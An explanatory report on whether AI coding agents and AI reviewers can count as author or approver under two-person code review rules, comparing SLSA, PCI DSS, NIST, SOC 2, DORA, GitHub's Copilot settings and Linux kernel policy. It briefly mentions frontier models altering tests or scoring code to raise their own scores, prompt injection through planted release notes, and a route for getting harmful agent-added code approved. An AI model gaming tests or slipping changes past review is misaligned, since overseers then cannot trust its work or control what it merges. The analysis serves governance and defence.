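# AI coding agents as authors and approvers under two-person review rules

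## What is a two-person review rule, and what is it for?

A two-person review rule requires someone other than the author of a software change to approve it before it takes effect. Some standards call this two-party review. The rule is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no actor can complete it alone.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the reasoning in a 1975 paper, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) reprints. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it.

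Organisations mostly wrote their review rules assuming that both the person who writes a change and the one who approves it would be human. AI systems now write many changes and in some places can approve them too, so organisations have to decide whether software can be the second party. The answer depends on what the second party is there to do.

### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose Ana, an engineer at an online shop, wants customers to stay logged in for 30 minutes of inactivity instead of 15. The shop keeps its code files and their history in a repository and builds the live site from the repository's main branch. Ana, the author, edits the code on a separate branch and opens a pull request (called a merge request on the hosting platform GitLab). This is a proposed code change that others can review before anyone merges it, and it shows how the new code differs from the current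 code. Her colleague Ben, the reviewer, reads these differences (the "diff"), asks questions, and either requests changes or approves. Merging then brings Ana's change into the main branch.

Ana can merge her change without waiting for Ben unless the hosting platform's settings prevent it. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that an administrator can make main a protected branch, which accepts changes only on conditions that the platform enforces. One such condition is a required approval, an approving review that must be given before a merge. Another is a passing status check, usually an automated test. The administrator can also require that changes to certain files be approved by their code owner, the person or team assigned to those files. GitHub's *About code owners* describes the file that makes these assignments, which can, for example, automatically send changes in the login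 code to the security team.

Whether two people see the whole change depends on GitHub's settings. If Ben approves and Ana then adds another edit, Ben's approval can still count, even though he has never read the new code. To prevent this, the administrator must set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals or to require that someone other than the last person to push approve the latest push. By default, the conditions do not apply to administrators. The shop could therefore have a two-person rule in its policy while its settings unintentionally let one person make a change alone.

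A service account is a repository account that software uses and that belongs to no particular person, such as the one that updates the shop's libraries overnight. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and submits code changes with some autonomy. If Ana types "keep customers logged in for 30 minutes" and leaves an agent to find and edit the files, run the tests and open the pull request, Ana is the requester. The pull request may also have an AI reviewer, an AI system that examines a proposed change and comments on it, or approves it where the platform and the organisation allow that.

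### What the second party is for

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on security and reliability, lists five benefits of involving another person: it reduces mistakes, deters bad actors, makes attacks harder, leaves a permanent record for later investigations, and reassures customers. Most of these benefits fall under three purposes.

**The rule helps catch mistakes.** Ana enters 30 in a setting measured in days, thinking it uses another unit, and Ben notices. In *Deploying Code*, another chapter of the book, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues give the example of a configuration change that turns on debugging features in the live system when the engineers meant them only for testing.

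The benefits of this review are less clear than its reputation suggests. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) collects the older evidence on human reviewers. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14 per cent concerned defects, while 29 per cent concerned general improvements to the code. Czerwonka and colleagues put possible defects at about 15 per cent of comments. These are shares of comments, though, and a single comment about a defect may still prevent a faulty release. McIntosh and colleagues found that, in three open-source projects, components whose changes were reviewed with little participation had more defects after release.

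Two-person review makes it harder for one person, or an attacker with one stolen account, to get a malicious change into the code. A contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user, cites this as a case that two-person review could have caught. An attacker who has phished an engineer's password can do whatever that engineer can do, but under the rule must also take over a reviewer's account or write a malicious change that looks harmless to the reviewer.

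Three contributors to SLSA wrote in April 2025 that two-party review was the strongest control they had against many of the threats to source code. They also admitted that it was controversial in their own community, since a project with a single maintainer has no second party. Spradlin and colleagues note that two-party review does nothing against colluding insiders or an attacker who holds several accounts.

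Their table of threats lists code review and automated testing as defenses against an accidental vulnerability, but only code review against a deliberate backdoor. A test checks only what somebody thought to check, and an insider can read the tests and write a backdoor they won't catch.

One purpose of a two-person review rule is to make a named person answerable for approving a change. Suppose a shop lengthens its login sessions, and thieves exploit this six months later. The approval record shows who judged the change safe, so the shop can ask that person why. Farrag and Saber take their idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences.

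The prospect of being held accountable also affects how people work beforehand, authors as much as reviewers. In interviews for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), engineers described code review as a strong check on their own work because they expected colleagues to read it. One of them equated it with their peers' "judgement". However, an approval record shows only that a party with authority approved the change, not what that party understood at the time.

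### Three tests for a second party

Each purpose sets a condition that the second party has to meet, and the conditions can come apart.

The first is *separate control*: someone other than the author must control the second party. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, describes an attacker who opens a pull request from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. It identifies robot accounts with permission to write or review code as a common route, because anyone who can influence the robot and also has their own account can act as two parties. If Ana can edit the instructions that tell an AI reviewer what to ignore, she has much of the control over that reviewer, even without its password.

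Catching mistakes depends on *independent judgement*. The second party must examine the change, be able to reach a different conclusion from the author's, and be able to refuse approval. Barrett and colleagues warn that a system of approvals has little value unless the technology and the social dynamics allow someone to say no.

A conscientious reviewer can also miss flaws because it shares the author's blind spots. Mistakes that two reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they make the second reviewer add less protection than its own accuracy suggests. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 of every 100 flawed changes in a general test. If its blind spots are unrelated to the author's, it will miss about 30 of every 100 flawed changes the author makes. If it tends to overlook whatever the author overlooked, it might miss 80, even though its test score is the same.

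Reviewers also need to see the choices they are meant to judge. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, argues that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. An agent may settle an open question by picking a default, and the diff shows only the resulting code. The paper suggests that the pull request should list every choice the task left unspecified. That seems sensible, though the suggestion rests on philosophical argument and hasn't yet been tested with a software team.

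The last condition is *answerability*. The organisation must be able to ask someone to explain the approval, and that person must face some consequence if the explanation is poor.

Ben usually passes all three tests without anyone having to check. He logs in with his own credentials. He has not already convinced himself that the change is right. His name is on the approval, so a bad one could damage his standing at work. A rule that requires "another person" therefore usually provides all three properties, which is probably why so few organisations ever had to spell them out. Familiar exceptions include the junior engineer whose manager is standing at the desk, the friend who approves everything, and the two colleagues whose centrally managed computers are compromised by the same intruder.

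Separate control and independent judgement need not come together in a software reviewer. If the shop runs an AI reviewer under a service account that only the security team can configure, but the reviewer uses the same model as the agent that wrote Ana's change, control is separate but the judgement may well not be independent. If the shop instead uses a different company's model but keeps its instructions in a file that Ana can edit, the judgement may be more independent, but control is less separate. An ordinary test suite maintained by another team is hard for Ana to influence, but it checks only for what its writers foresaw.

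An AI reviewer cannot be answerable in Bovens's sense. It will produce an explanation on request, but the company using it cannot discipline it, and its vendor does not accept responsibility in its place. Farrag and Saber compared eighteen policy documents from seven providers with the product documentation of four coding tools, including Cursor. Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates a change and records the result as an approval, but its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion. So if anyone is answerable, it is a person at the customer company, who may never have seen the change.

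Accountability to peers weakens as well. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), another interview study, engineers felt accountable to their team when colleagues reviewed their code. When a language model reviewed it, they described a personal responsibility to their own professional standards. That may be enough for a conscientious engineer, but a review rule exists partly for engineers who are less conscientious, and for conscientious ones on bad days.

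### Why the rule matters at an AI developer

At a company that trains AI models, one merged change can do damage that a later change cannot undo. Training code determines which behaviour is rewarded, so an error there can shape the model, and correcting the code afterwards does not change a model that has already been trained. A change to monitoring can switch off a log or raise the threshold for an alert, which also removes the evidence that anything is wrong. A change can also let someone copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy has the model. Spradlin and colleagues describe the general form of this threat, in which an adversary alters the permissions on a cloud storage folder to take data out. They propose reviewing permissions in the same way as code.

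Two incidents at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, show how easily one person can change an AI system without review. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. In February 2025, Grok temporarily refused to use sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed a change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Three months later, Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said it had a review process for prompt changes but someone had circumvented it. The public could see Grok's odd answers, but would not have seen a quiet change to monitoring or access permissions.

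At these companies, the author of a change may be the company's own model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, writes much of Anthropic's code. *(No) Separation of Concerns* cites a report that frontier models modified tests or scoring code to raise their own scores. An agent that does this looks a lot like the insider the rule was meant to stop, an authorised author whose change serves a goal other than the organisation's.

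### From suggestions to agents, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 most AI coding tools suggested a line or a function in the editor, and the engineer decided whether to accept it and opened the pull request. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes the later shift to agents that inspect a repository, modify files, create branches and open pull requests themselves. According to the paper, reviewers rarely know how each line was produced and have to infer who takes responsibility for a change from clues such as its description, its tests and how the contributor responds to questions.

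AI systems also began reviewing pull requests at nearly the same time. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026 and identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents. Of these, 248,641, or 8.8 per cent, had at least one review by an AI system. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the quarterly number of agent-written pull requests reviewed by a different AI product rose from 57 to 25,492, and the number reviewed by the same product rose from 40 to 57,080.

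People may have reviewed many of these changes as well, since the data cover only the AI reviews. But the pairings bear directly on independent judgement. Where an AI system reviewed a pull request by GitHub's Copilot, the reviewer was Copilot again about 96 per cent of the time. (Two products can run on one underlying model, and one product can offer several, so this is only a rough guide to shared blind spots.)

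In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. Five days later, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically once it meets every condition. If a repository requires one approval, counts AI approvals and allows automatic merging, a change may be merged without any person having to read it.

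## What do written standards require of the second party?

A company that merges changes on an AI approval alone may have promised a customer, a card network or a regulator that every change gets a second review. Whether the AI approval breaks that promise depends on the wording of the standard the company follows. Some standards require a human approver, while others require only that approval be a separate function or that the company approve its changes in some way.

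### SLSA counts humans

SLSA's *Source*, the part of the specification on how code gets into a repository, has four levels, and only the highest requires code review. It belongs to version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) published as a release candidate in November. At Level 4, called "two-party review", two or more "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. Each party must be human, because the specification defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes".

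SLSA requires two different trusted persons, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. Suppose the online shop has authorised both Ana and Ben, and Ana asks a coding agent to lengthen the login session.

| How the change reaches the main branch | Trusted persons who count | Meets Level 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uploads the agent's code from her own account; Ben approves | Ana and Ben | Yes |
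| The agent uploads from its own account; Ben approves | Ben | No |
| The agent uploads; Ana and Ben both approve | Ana and Ben | Yes |
| The agent uploads; Ana and an AI reviewer approve | Ana | No |
| Ana uploads; an AI reviewer approves | Ana | No |

The second row is surprising because the change fails even though two people took part in it. Ana asked for the change and Ben reviewed it, but Ana neither uploaded nor reviewed anything. The change would have passed if she had pushed identical code from her own account. The specification's list of roles doesn't define an uploader, so the shop could argue that Ana uploaded the code through the agent. It would be safer to have her review the agent's pull request as well, because that satisfies the second combination however one defines an uploader and makes her look at code she has so far only described.

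In every row, the shop needs the same two humans whether or not an AI also approves the change. The AI reviewer can still find problems, and the shop can block a merge until someone has dealt with them. The two humans also have to approve the final version, including any fix the agent pushes in response to the AI reviewer's comments.

Requiring a human reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer pays attention. SLSA lists "rubber stamping", in which a reviewer approves a change without reviewing it, among the threats it does not currently address. Ben's approval therefore counts toward Level 4 even if he is careless, while an AI reviewer's does not, however thorough the review. Requiring a human makes more sense for keeping control in separate hands than for catching mistakes, since an attacker who has taken over Ana's account still needs Ben's.

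### Can a coding agent be a "trusted robot"?

Level 4's one exception for software lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, so that, for example, a bot can merge a change without two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the libraries a project uses, and bots that move code between repositories. The exemption waives the review but does not make the robot a trusted person, so an AI reviewer with this status still could not give the second approval for Ana's change.

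The shop might try to use the exemption for its coding agent's own changes. Under the definition, the organisation must authorise the robot to act in "explicitly defined contexts", and no one may be able to influence its "identity and codebase" unilaterally. Suppose that only the security team controls the agent's account, and that two people review every change to the agent's software. Ana's request changes neither the account nor the software. If the shop has also defined what the agent may work on, the agent meets both conditions as they are literally worded.

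On a sensible reading, a coding agent that acts on one person's free-form prompt should not qualify for the exemption given to robots. That exemption was reasonable because controlling an ordinary bot's codebase was a good way to control its behaviour. Dependabot's code determines nearly everything it does, and a developer cannot ask it for a backdoor. With a coding agent, the prompt matters at least as much as the code. The same agent, with its code unchanged, can lengthen a login session for one person and weaken a password check for another, depending on what they type. SLSA's warning about people who can influence robot accounts also applies whether or not those people can change the robots' code.

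An agent with a narrow standing job comes closer. The shop could run one every night to update libraries, using a fixed prompt that two people have approved and permission to edit only the file that lists library versions. No employee would steer it from day to day. Outsiders still might, because the agent may read release notes they wrote, and a language model can follow instructions planted in its input (an attack called prompt injection).

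It is also hard to prove that a coding agent is a trusted robot. SLSA's advice on assessing hosting platforms gives an example of a control for such robots, which is to build the robot from source code that has itself reached Level 4, so that two people have agreed to every change. A company can do this for the software that surrounds a model, but reviewing that software reveals little about what the model will do, because the model's behaviour comes largely from weights that nobody wrote by hand. The vendor may also replace the model without the customer's involvement, but that alone can't rule an agent out, because GitHub controls Dependabot in much the same way and the specification still names it as an example of a trusted robot.

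The specification is not entirely consistent about exceptions. Its requirements permit them for robots, but its threats page describes an attacker who compromises a robot that can submit code without review, and recommends two-person review "ignoring the robot". The same page advises removing exceptions in general, and gives the example of a project that exempts documentation from review, where an attacker submits a malicious program named help.md. An organization that exempts its coding agent could meet the requirements and still be vulnerable to the compromised-robot attack.

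From Level 3, SLSA encourages organisations to define their own controls and publish them in the signed records that accompany each version of the code. AI review fits more comfortably as one of these controls than as the second person's review. The shop could declare in those records that an AI reviewer examined every change, and its customers could decide how much to rely on that without mistaking the AI for a second person.

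### When one human approval is not enough

For open-source projects with many regular users, the Open Source Security Foundation's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) requires "at least one non-author human approval" before a merge. An AI approval cannot satisfy this requirement.

But the wording has a gap when an agent writes the code, presumably because the drafters assumed a human author. With a human author, approval from one non-author human means that two people were involved. If the agent counts as the author, Ana is a non-author human, so she can approve work she requested herself and still meet the literal requirement. The same change would fail under SLSA because only one trusted person was involved. An attacker with Ana's account could ask the agent for a malicious change and then approve it. A project can close the gap by requiring approval from a human who is neither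 the author nor the requester.

OpenSSF also maintains Scorecard, a tool that rates projects from 0 to 10 on a series of security checks and scans a million of the most critical open-source projects every week. One check measures whether a project requires human code review before merging. A 2024 version of the documentation states that reviews by bots, including AI-powered ones, "do not count as code review". It explains that a bot's review gives no confidence that a second person understands the change, which would matter if, for instance, its originator suddenly became unavailable.

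A more accurate AI reviewer would not remove this objection. The point of Ben's review is that he will still know how login sessions work if Ana leaves the shop. A model could help a new engineer by explaining the code, but it can explain what the code does more reliably than why Ana chose 30 minutes, unless she wrote the reason down.

Scorecard lets analysis by bots count toward a separate check for tools that scan source code for security flaws. In a result from April 2026, Scorecard (2026) still described the review check as one for human code review. It gave one young project 10 out of 10 for scanning all its commits automatically, but 0 for code review because none of its 27 recent sets of changes had an approval.

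Scorecard's review score is only a rough guide to whether two people were involved. The check looks at about 30 recent commits and counts a change as reviewed if it has an approval or if different accounts committed and merged it. An agent's commit that Ana merges could therefore count as reviewed even if no one else saw it. OpenSSF warns that the checks are heuristics with false positives and false negatives, and that Scorecard is not meant as a definitive requirement for every project.

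### PCI DSS requires a person only for manual review

If the shop handles payment card data, it must also follow PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard. Requirement 6.2.3 covers the review of a company's own custom software before release. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces one of its clauses from version 4.0.1. When code is reviewed manually, "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about code review and secure coding must review each change, and management must review and approve it before release. The accompanying note refers to knowledgeable personnel, so "individuals" means people, not AI systems.

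But the clause applies only if the company performs manual reviews. The parent requirement, also on WithPCI, permits "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". A company that reviews its code only with software falls outside the clause about individuals. An AI reviewer seems to fit the word "automated", even if the drafters had simpler code scanners in mind. On this wording, an AI reviewer that covers everything in 6.2.3 can do the entire required review, which is the opposite of the result under SLSA.

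The shop therefore takes on the conditions about independent individuals and management approval if Ben reads the code, but neither applies if an AI reviewer replaces him. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* paraphrases a note that describes management as someone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so manual review can involve three people, while automated review may involve none. Under requirement 6.5.1, the shop would still need documented approval by "authorized parties" before changing its live systems, but that phrase does not specify whether a party has to be human.

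Older wording may explain why many people remember a stricter rule. GitLab's *Merge requests*, a feature request on the company's public issue tracker, quotes parts of the 2018 text, in which the condition about individuals appears under the review of custom code in general. *Code Reviews*, a page that the security company SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, still says that the review may be manual or automatic but that "someone other than the original author" has to do it. The page cites the old requirement number, and the current text doesn't support its summary. But a PCI assessor might share that view, so the shop should ask its own assessor before it drops human review.

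PCI DSS also offers a "customized approach", in which a company meets a requirement's stated objective with a control it designs itself. A blog post on jcmunera.pages.dev recommends this for AI-specific risks but warns that the documentation is burdensome. The approach would not help much here, because the objective of 6.2.3.1 is that no one can bypass the *manual* review process and that the process finds vulnerabilities. The company would still have to explain how software performs a manual review.

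### NIST, SOC 2 and DORA leave more to the organisation

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, which federal agencies use and many companies borrow from. Two of its controls are relevant to code approval, and one requires people more explicitly than the other.

Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to separate and to set access permissions accordingly. The discussion beneath the control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". Software can hold a role, so these words do not exclude an AI approver. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". That aim is not met if one person can steer both the agent that writes a change and the AI that approves it, because that person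 does not need an accomplice.

CM-5(4) is stricter. An organisation chooses the system components it covers and must enforce "dual authorization" for changes to them. The requirement doesn't mention people, but the discussion, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, refers to "two qualified individuals" and gives "two-person control" as another name. These individuals must have the skill to judge whether a change is correct, and they are accountable for it. The discussion explains the control and adds no requirements of its own, but it refers to people so consistently that a company would have only a weak argument for counting an AI as the second party. An AI reviewer may well have the skill, but it cannot be accountable. The discussion also suggests rotating the duty among individuals to reduce the risk of collusion, which swapping one copy of a model for another would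 not do.

SOC 2 does not specify who must approve a change. It is a type of report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under criterion CC8.1, "the entity", meaning the company, authorises, tests, approves and implements changes, among other steps, to meet its objectives. The company designs its own controls to meet the criterion. The accountant judges whether the design is suitable and, in the more demanding type of report, whether the controls worked over a period of months.

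A company's own wording can therefore matter more than the AICPA's. If the company writes in its control description that "a second engineer approves every change", an AI approval violates the control, and the auditor should report an exception. If it rewrites the description to allow AI approval for some changes, the auditor has to decide whether the new design is good enough. Intercom, a customer-service software company, states that its AI approvals meet SOC 2. CC8.1 does not rule this out, but another company's auditor might disagree.

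DORA, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their technology in a controlled manner. The detailed rules, in Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, also require the "independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them.

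A function is a part of an organisation's work, and software can carry out some of it. Under DORA, an approver's independence depends on who runs it. If the engineering team configures the AI reviewer that approves its own changes, the approval is hardly independent. If a separate risk team runs the AI reviewer, the case for independence is stronger. On a strict reading, that reviewer might even have a stronger case than Ben, if he and Ana are on the same team and both request and implement changes. DORA separately makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing its technology risk, so people remain answerable for the process even where nobody is answerable for a particular approval.

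### What standards bodies and auditors have said about AI review

The AICPA, ISACA (the professional association for IT auditors) and the EU's financial supervisors appear to have issued no official guidance on whether an AI approval can serve as the independent approval of a code change. A company that uses an AI approval this way under SOC 2 or DORA is relying on its own interpretation and on its auditor's or supervisor's agreement.

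The nearest statement from a standards body is about auditors. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), from PCI SSC, the council that maintains PCI DSS, states that "AI cannot assume the role of an assessor", the person who checks a company's compliance. AI can help analyse data and review documents, but a human lead assessor makes the critical judgements and answers for the accuracy of the report. In announcing the guidance, PCI SSC also warned that AI can introduce false positives, incorrect assumptions and biases. The guidance is not a ruling on code review, where the council's own standard permits automation, but it suggests that assessors who may not delegate judgement to AI could be slow to accept a company's doing so.

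P-SSCRM, a framework for managing risk in software supply chains, includes AI-generated code among the code that needs peer review (*P.4.1 Security code review*). It recommends manual review by another programmer, which it calls "essential" for finding vulnerabilities inserted on purpose, and describes automated tools as a beneficial supplement. Its example of an automated tool is static analysis, which looks for known patterns in code. The recommendation may underrate current AI reviewers, because a language model can identify the purpose of a change and static analysis can't. But there would need to be evidence that AI reviewers catch deliberate attacks, and not only ordinary bugs.

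If a standard permits automated review, the company still has to prove that the review took place. Under the testing procedures for PCI DSS 6.2.3, as WithPCI gives them, assessors examine the company's written procedures, interview the responsible staff, and check evidence that actual changes went through every element of the required review. An AI reviewer's approval alone would be weak evidence of this. The company would do better to keep the version of the code the AI reviewed, the instructions it had at the time, its findings, and a record of what happened to each finding. It would also need an employee who can explain the process in the interview.

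## Who is the author when an agent writes a change and a person accepts it?

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to lengthen the shop's login sessions, and the agent opens the pull request from its own account. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but the agent is the recorded author. If GitHub treats the agent like any other author, Ana can approve the change. The record will show two parties, although Ana is the only person who took part.

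This requester problem defeats the rule's protection against a stolen account, because whoever has Ana's password can both request a change and approve it.

It also weakens the check for honest mistakes, though less completely. Ana didn't write the code, so she may well notice if the agent has entered 30 days where she asked for 30 minutes. But if the shop's policy is to log customers out after 15 minutes and Ana has forgotten it, the agent's code will look right to her because it does what she asked. She is therefore more likely to catch errors in how the agent carried out her request than errors in the request itself.

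### GitHub does not count the requester's approval

Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, as of September 2026, if Ana asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for a pull request, her approval does not count toward the required number of approvals. Another reviewer has to approve the pull request before anyone can merge it.

GitHub has changed the details since 2025. During the agent's public preview, GitHub barred requesters from approving in repositories that required approvals, according to *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*. By the end of July 2025, they could approve but the approval did not count, according to the Spanish edition of that page, *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*. Both versions covered only pull requests started by assigning an issue (a written task or bug report) to Copilot. By spring 2026, GitHub had extended the wording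 to any pull request that a person asks Copilot to create.

Letting Ana give an approval that doesn't count helps an organization that wants to reach SLSA's Level 4, where a change uploaded by an agent passes only if two people approve it. Ben has to approve either way, but GitHub's record can now show both approvals.

The July 2025 page also had a rule for repositories that required someone to approve the latest push. In those repositories, the final push to a Copilot pull request needed one more approval than usual, so a repository that normally required one would need two. The person who had started the pull request could not give either approval, but someone who had only requested the latest edit could.

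GitHub did not explain the extra approval there, but it makes sense if Ana opens the pull request and Ben then comments to ask Copilot to store the timeout differently. Copilot pushes the new code. Because Ben did not push it, the latest-push setting would accept his approval, even though he asked for the edit. Requiring a second approval means that a third colleague, Carla, has to approve it too.

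GitHub's instructions from spring and September 2026 still include the rule about the requester but no longer include the extra approval. It is unclear whether GitHub still enforces the extra approval, but an administrator can find out in a few minutes by trying Ben's case in a test repository. If GitHub has dropped it and counts Ben's approval, an attacker with Ben's account could wait for Ana to start a Copilot pull request, ask Copilot to add something harmful, and approve the result. The record would show two people even if only the attacker had seen the harmful code.

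Pull requests that a person opened can have the same weakness. In October 2025, when someone asked Copilot to change a colleague's pull request, it put the edits in a separate pull request, which the colleague had to merge before the original changed (GitHub, 2025). By spring 2026, Copilot pushed such edits straight to the existing branch unless the person asked for a separate pull request. This is quicker, but an edit that Ben requests can now become part of Ana's pull request without her accepting it.

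An organization can avoid depending on these details by adopting its own broader rule that nobody who asked an agent for any part of a change can be the second party for it.

The shop may need such a rule for other agents anyway. GitHub runs Copilot, so it has a record of who started each task. If the shop runs a different agent under a service account, GitHub may have no record of who prompted it. The shop would have to record the requester itself and add a status check that fails when the only approval comes from that person.

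### Agents that work under a developer's name

Many developers run agents on their own computers. When Ana does this, the agent edits her copy of the code, saves the edits as a commit (a recorded set of changes) and pushes it with her credentials. The commit carries her name and her account opens the pull request, so GitHub treats the change like any other written by a person.

The name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote it, because Git, the version-control software that GitHub is built on, lets people type anything in the author line. *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a 2026 thread on the Python project's forum, shows how easily an agent's name can disappear. A developer had used Copilot to draft a fix for Python, and the commits named Copilot as their author. Python's contributors must sign a licence agreement, so the bot that checks for signatures held up the change. The developer was reluctant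 to remove Copilot's name because that seemed less transparent, but eventually rewrote the commits to do so. Another participant called this the right solution for now and advised developers to have their agents commit under the developers' own names.

An agent that works under Ana's name doesn't complicate counting the people involved. GitHub won't let Ana approve her own pull request, so Ben has to approve it, and two people take part. If the agent had submitted the same code from its own account, the team would have needed a special rule to ensure that two people took part.

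When an agent writes Ana's change, Ben loses a clue about how to review it. If a colleague has written a change by hand, he can usually assume that she understands it and can explain any odd line. Ana may have only described the task and seen that the tests passed, and the pull request doesn't have to show this.

### Parties, people and readers

The table below is for a rule that requires one approval. Ana counts as involved whenever she requested the change. In the last column, a person counts if they wrote the code or gave the approval, on the generous assumption that people read what they approve.

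| Arrangement | Parties the platform counts | People involved | People who must have read the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes the code; Ben approves | 2: Ana and Ben | 2 | 2 |
| An agent writes it from its own account; Ana, the requester, approves | 2: the agent and Ana. With GitHub's Copilot rule, only the agent, so GitHub blocks the merge | 1 | 1: Ana |
| An agent writes it from its own account; Ben approves | 2: the agent and Ben | 2 | 1: Ben |
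| Ana directs an agent on her own computer; Ben approves | 2: Ana and Ben | 2 | 1: Ben |
| An agent writes it from its own account; an AI reviewer approves | 2: the agent and the AI reviewer, if the platform counts AI approvals | 1 | 0 |

Every arrangement can produce two parties on at least one platform, even the arrangement in which nobody reads the code. On GitHub, that arrangement is possible only if an administrator turns on Copilot's approvals, which GitHub says are off by default.

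The loss of a reader is easier to overlook when Ben approves an agent's code, because two people took part and the change satisfies the rule. Requiring one approval used to leave the shop with two people who knew the code, since the author had to know it to write it. When an agent writes the code, only Ben is certain to know it under the same rule.

Requiring two approvals would not fix this on a Copilot pull request. Ana's approval wouldn't count, so the team would need Ben and Carla to approve, and Ana could still skip reading the code. A simpler fix is to keep the requirement at one approval and add a status check that also requires approval from the requester, Ana. The check can't establish how carefully she read the code, but it records that she approved it.

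### The Linux kernel requires a person to sign

Hosting platforms count accounts. Open-source projects that have written policies on AI have been more concerned with who answers for the code.

Contributors to the Linux kernel submit changes as patches by email. Each patch carries a Signed-off-by line, in which the contributor certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix and try to verify that it works, but a person must send it.

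The policy followed a discussion at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of leading kernel developers. They agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

The policy requires whoever directed the agent to review the code it wrote, so if contributors follow it, a person has read the code even though no person wrote it. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds another sign-off, so a contributor's patch normally carries at least two people's names. But a sign-off certifies where code came from, and a careless contributor can add one to code they have barely looked at.

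The kernel policy that shipped with Linux 7.0 also asked contributors to label AI-assisted patches with an Assisted-by line naming the AI tool and model version. Less than a year later, in July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that model names were free advertising for software companies and provided little useful information. In the discussion of the patch, documentation maintainer Jonathan Corbet pointed out that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches.

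Layton (2026) proposed dropping the requirement, partly because not every contributor followed it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected that he wanted to know about AI use when he reviewed a patch, and that the project should get more people to comply. But Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that even when a patch had a tag, he had no idea how the contributor had used a language model, and when it had none, he had no idea whether they had used one. Babka (2026) added that the project could not enforce the tag, because a contributor can deny having used AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

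The 2026 summit agreed in October to drop the disclosure rule. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 sets of changes (about 10 per cent) in the Linux 7.3 development cycle had carried the tag by then. One maintainer at the summit guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Kroah-Hartman also supported removal by then, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). By November the kernel's policy no longer had a section on attribution, but it still banned sign-offs by AI agents.

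The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks for disclosure, in a form that may be more useful. It asks contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the patch, and to include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. That would address Hildenbrand's complaint that he couldn't tell how people had used AI. A maintainer may respond by asking for more tests, asking the contributor to explain the code, or rejecting the patch. The guidelines tell contributors not to send a patch if they cannot defend everything in it.

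### Other projects still use tags

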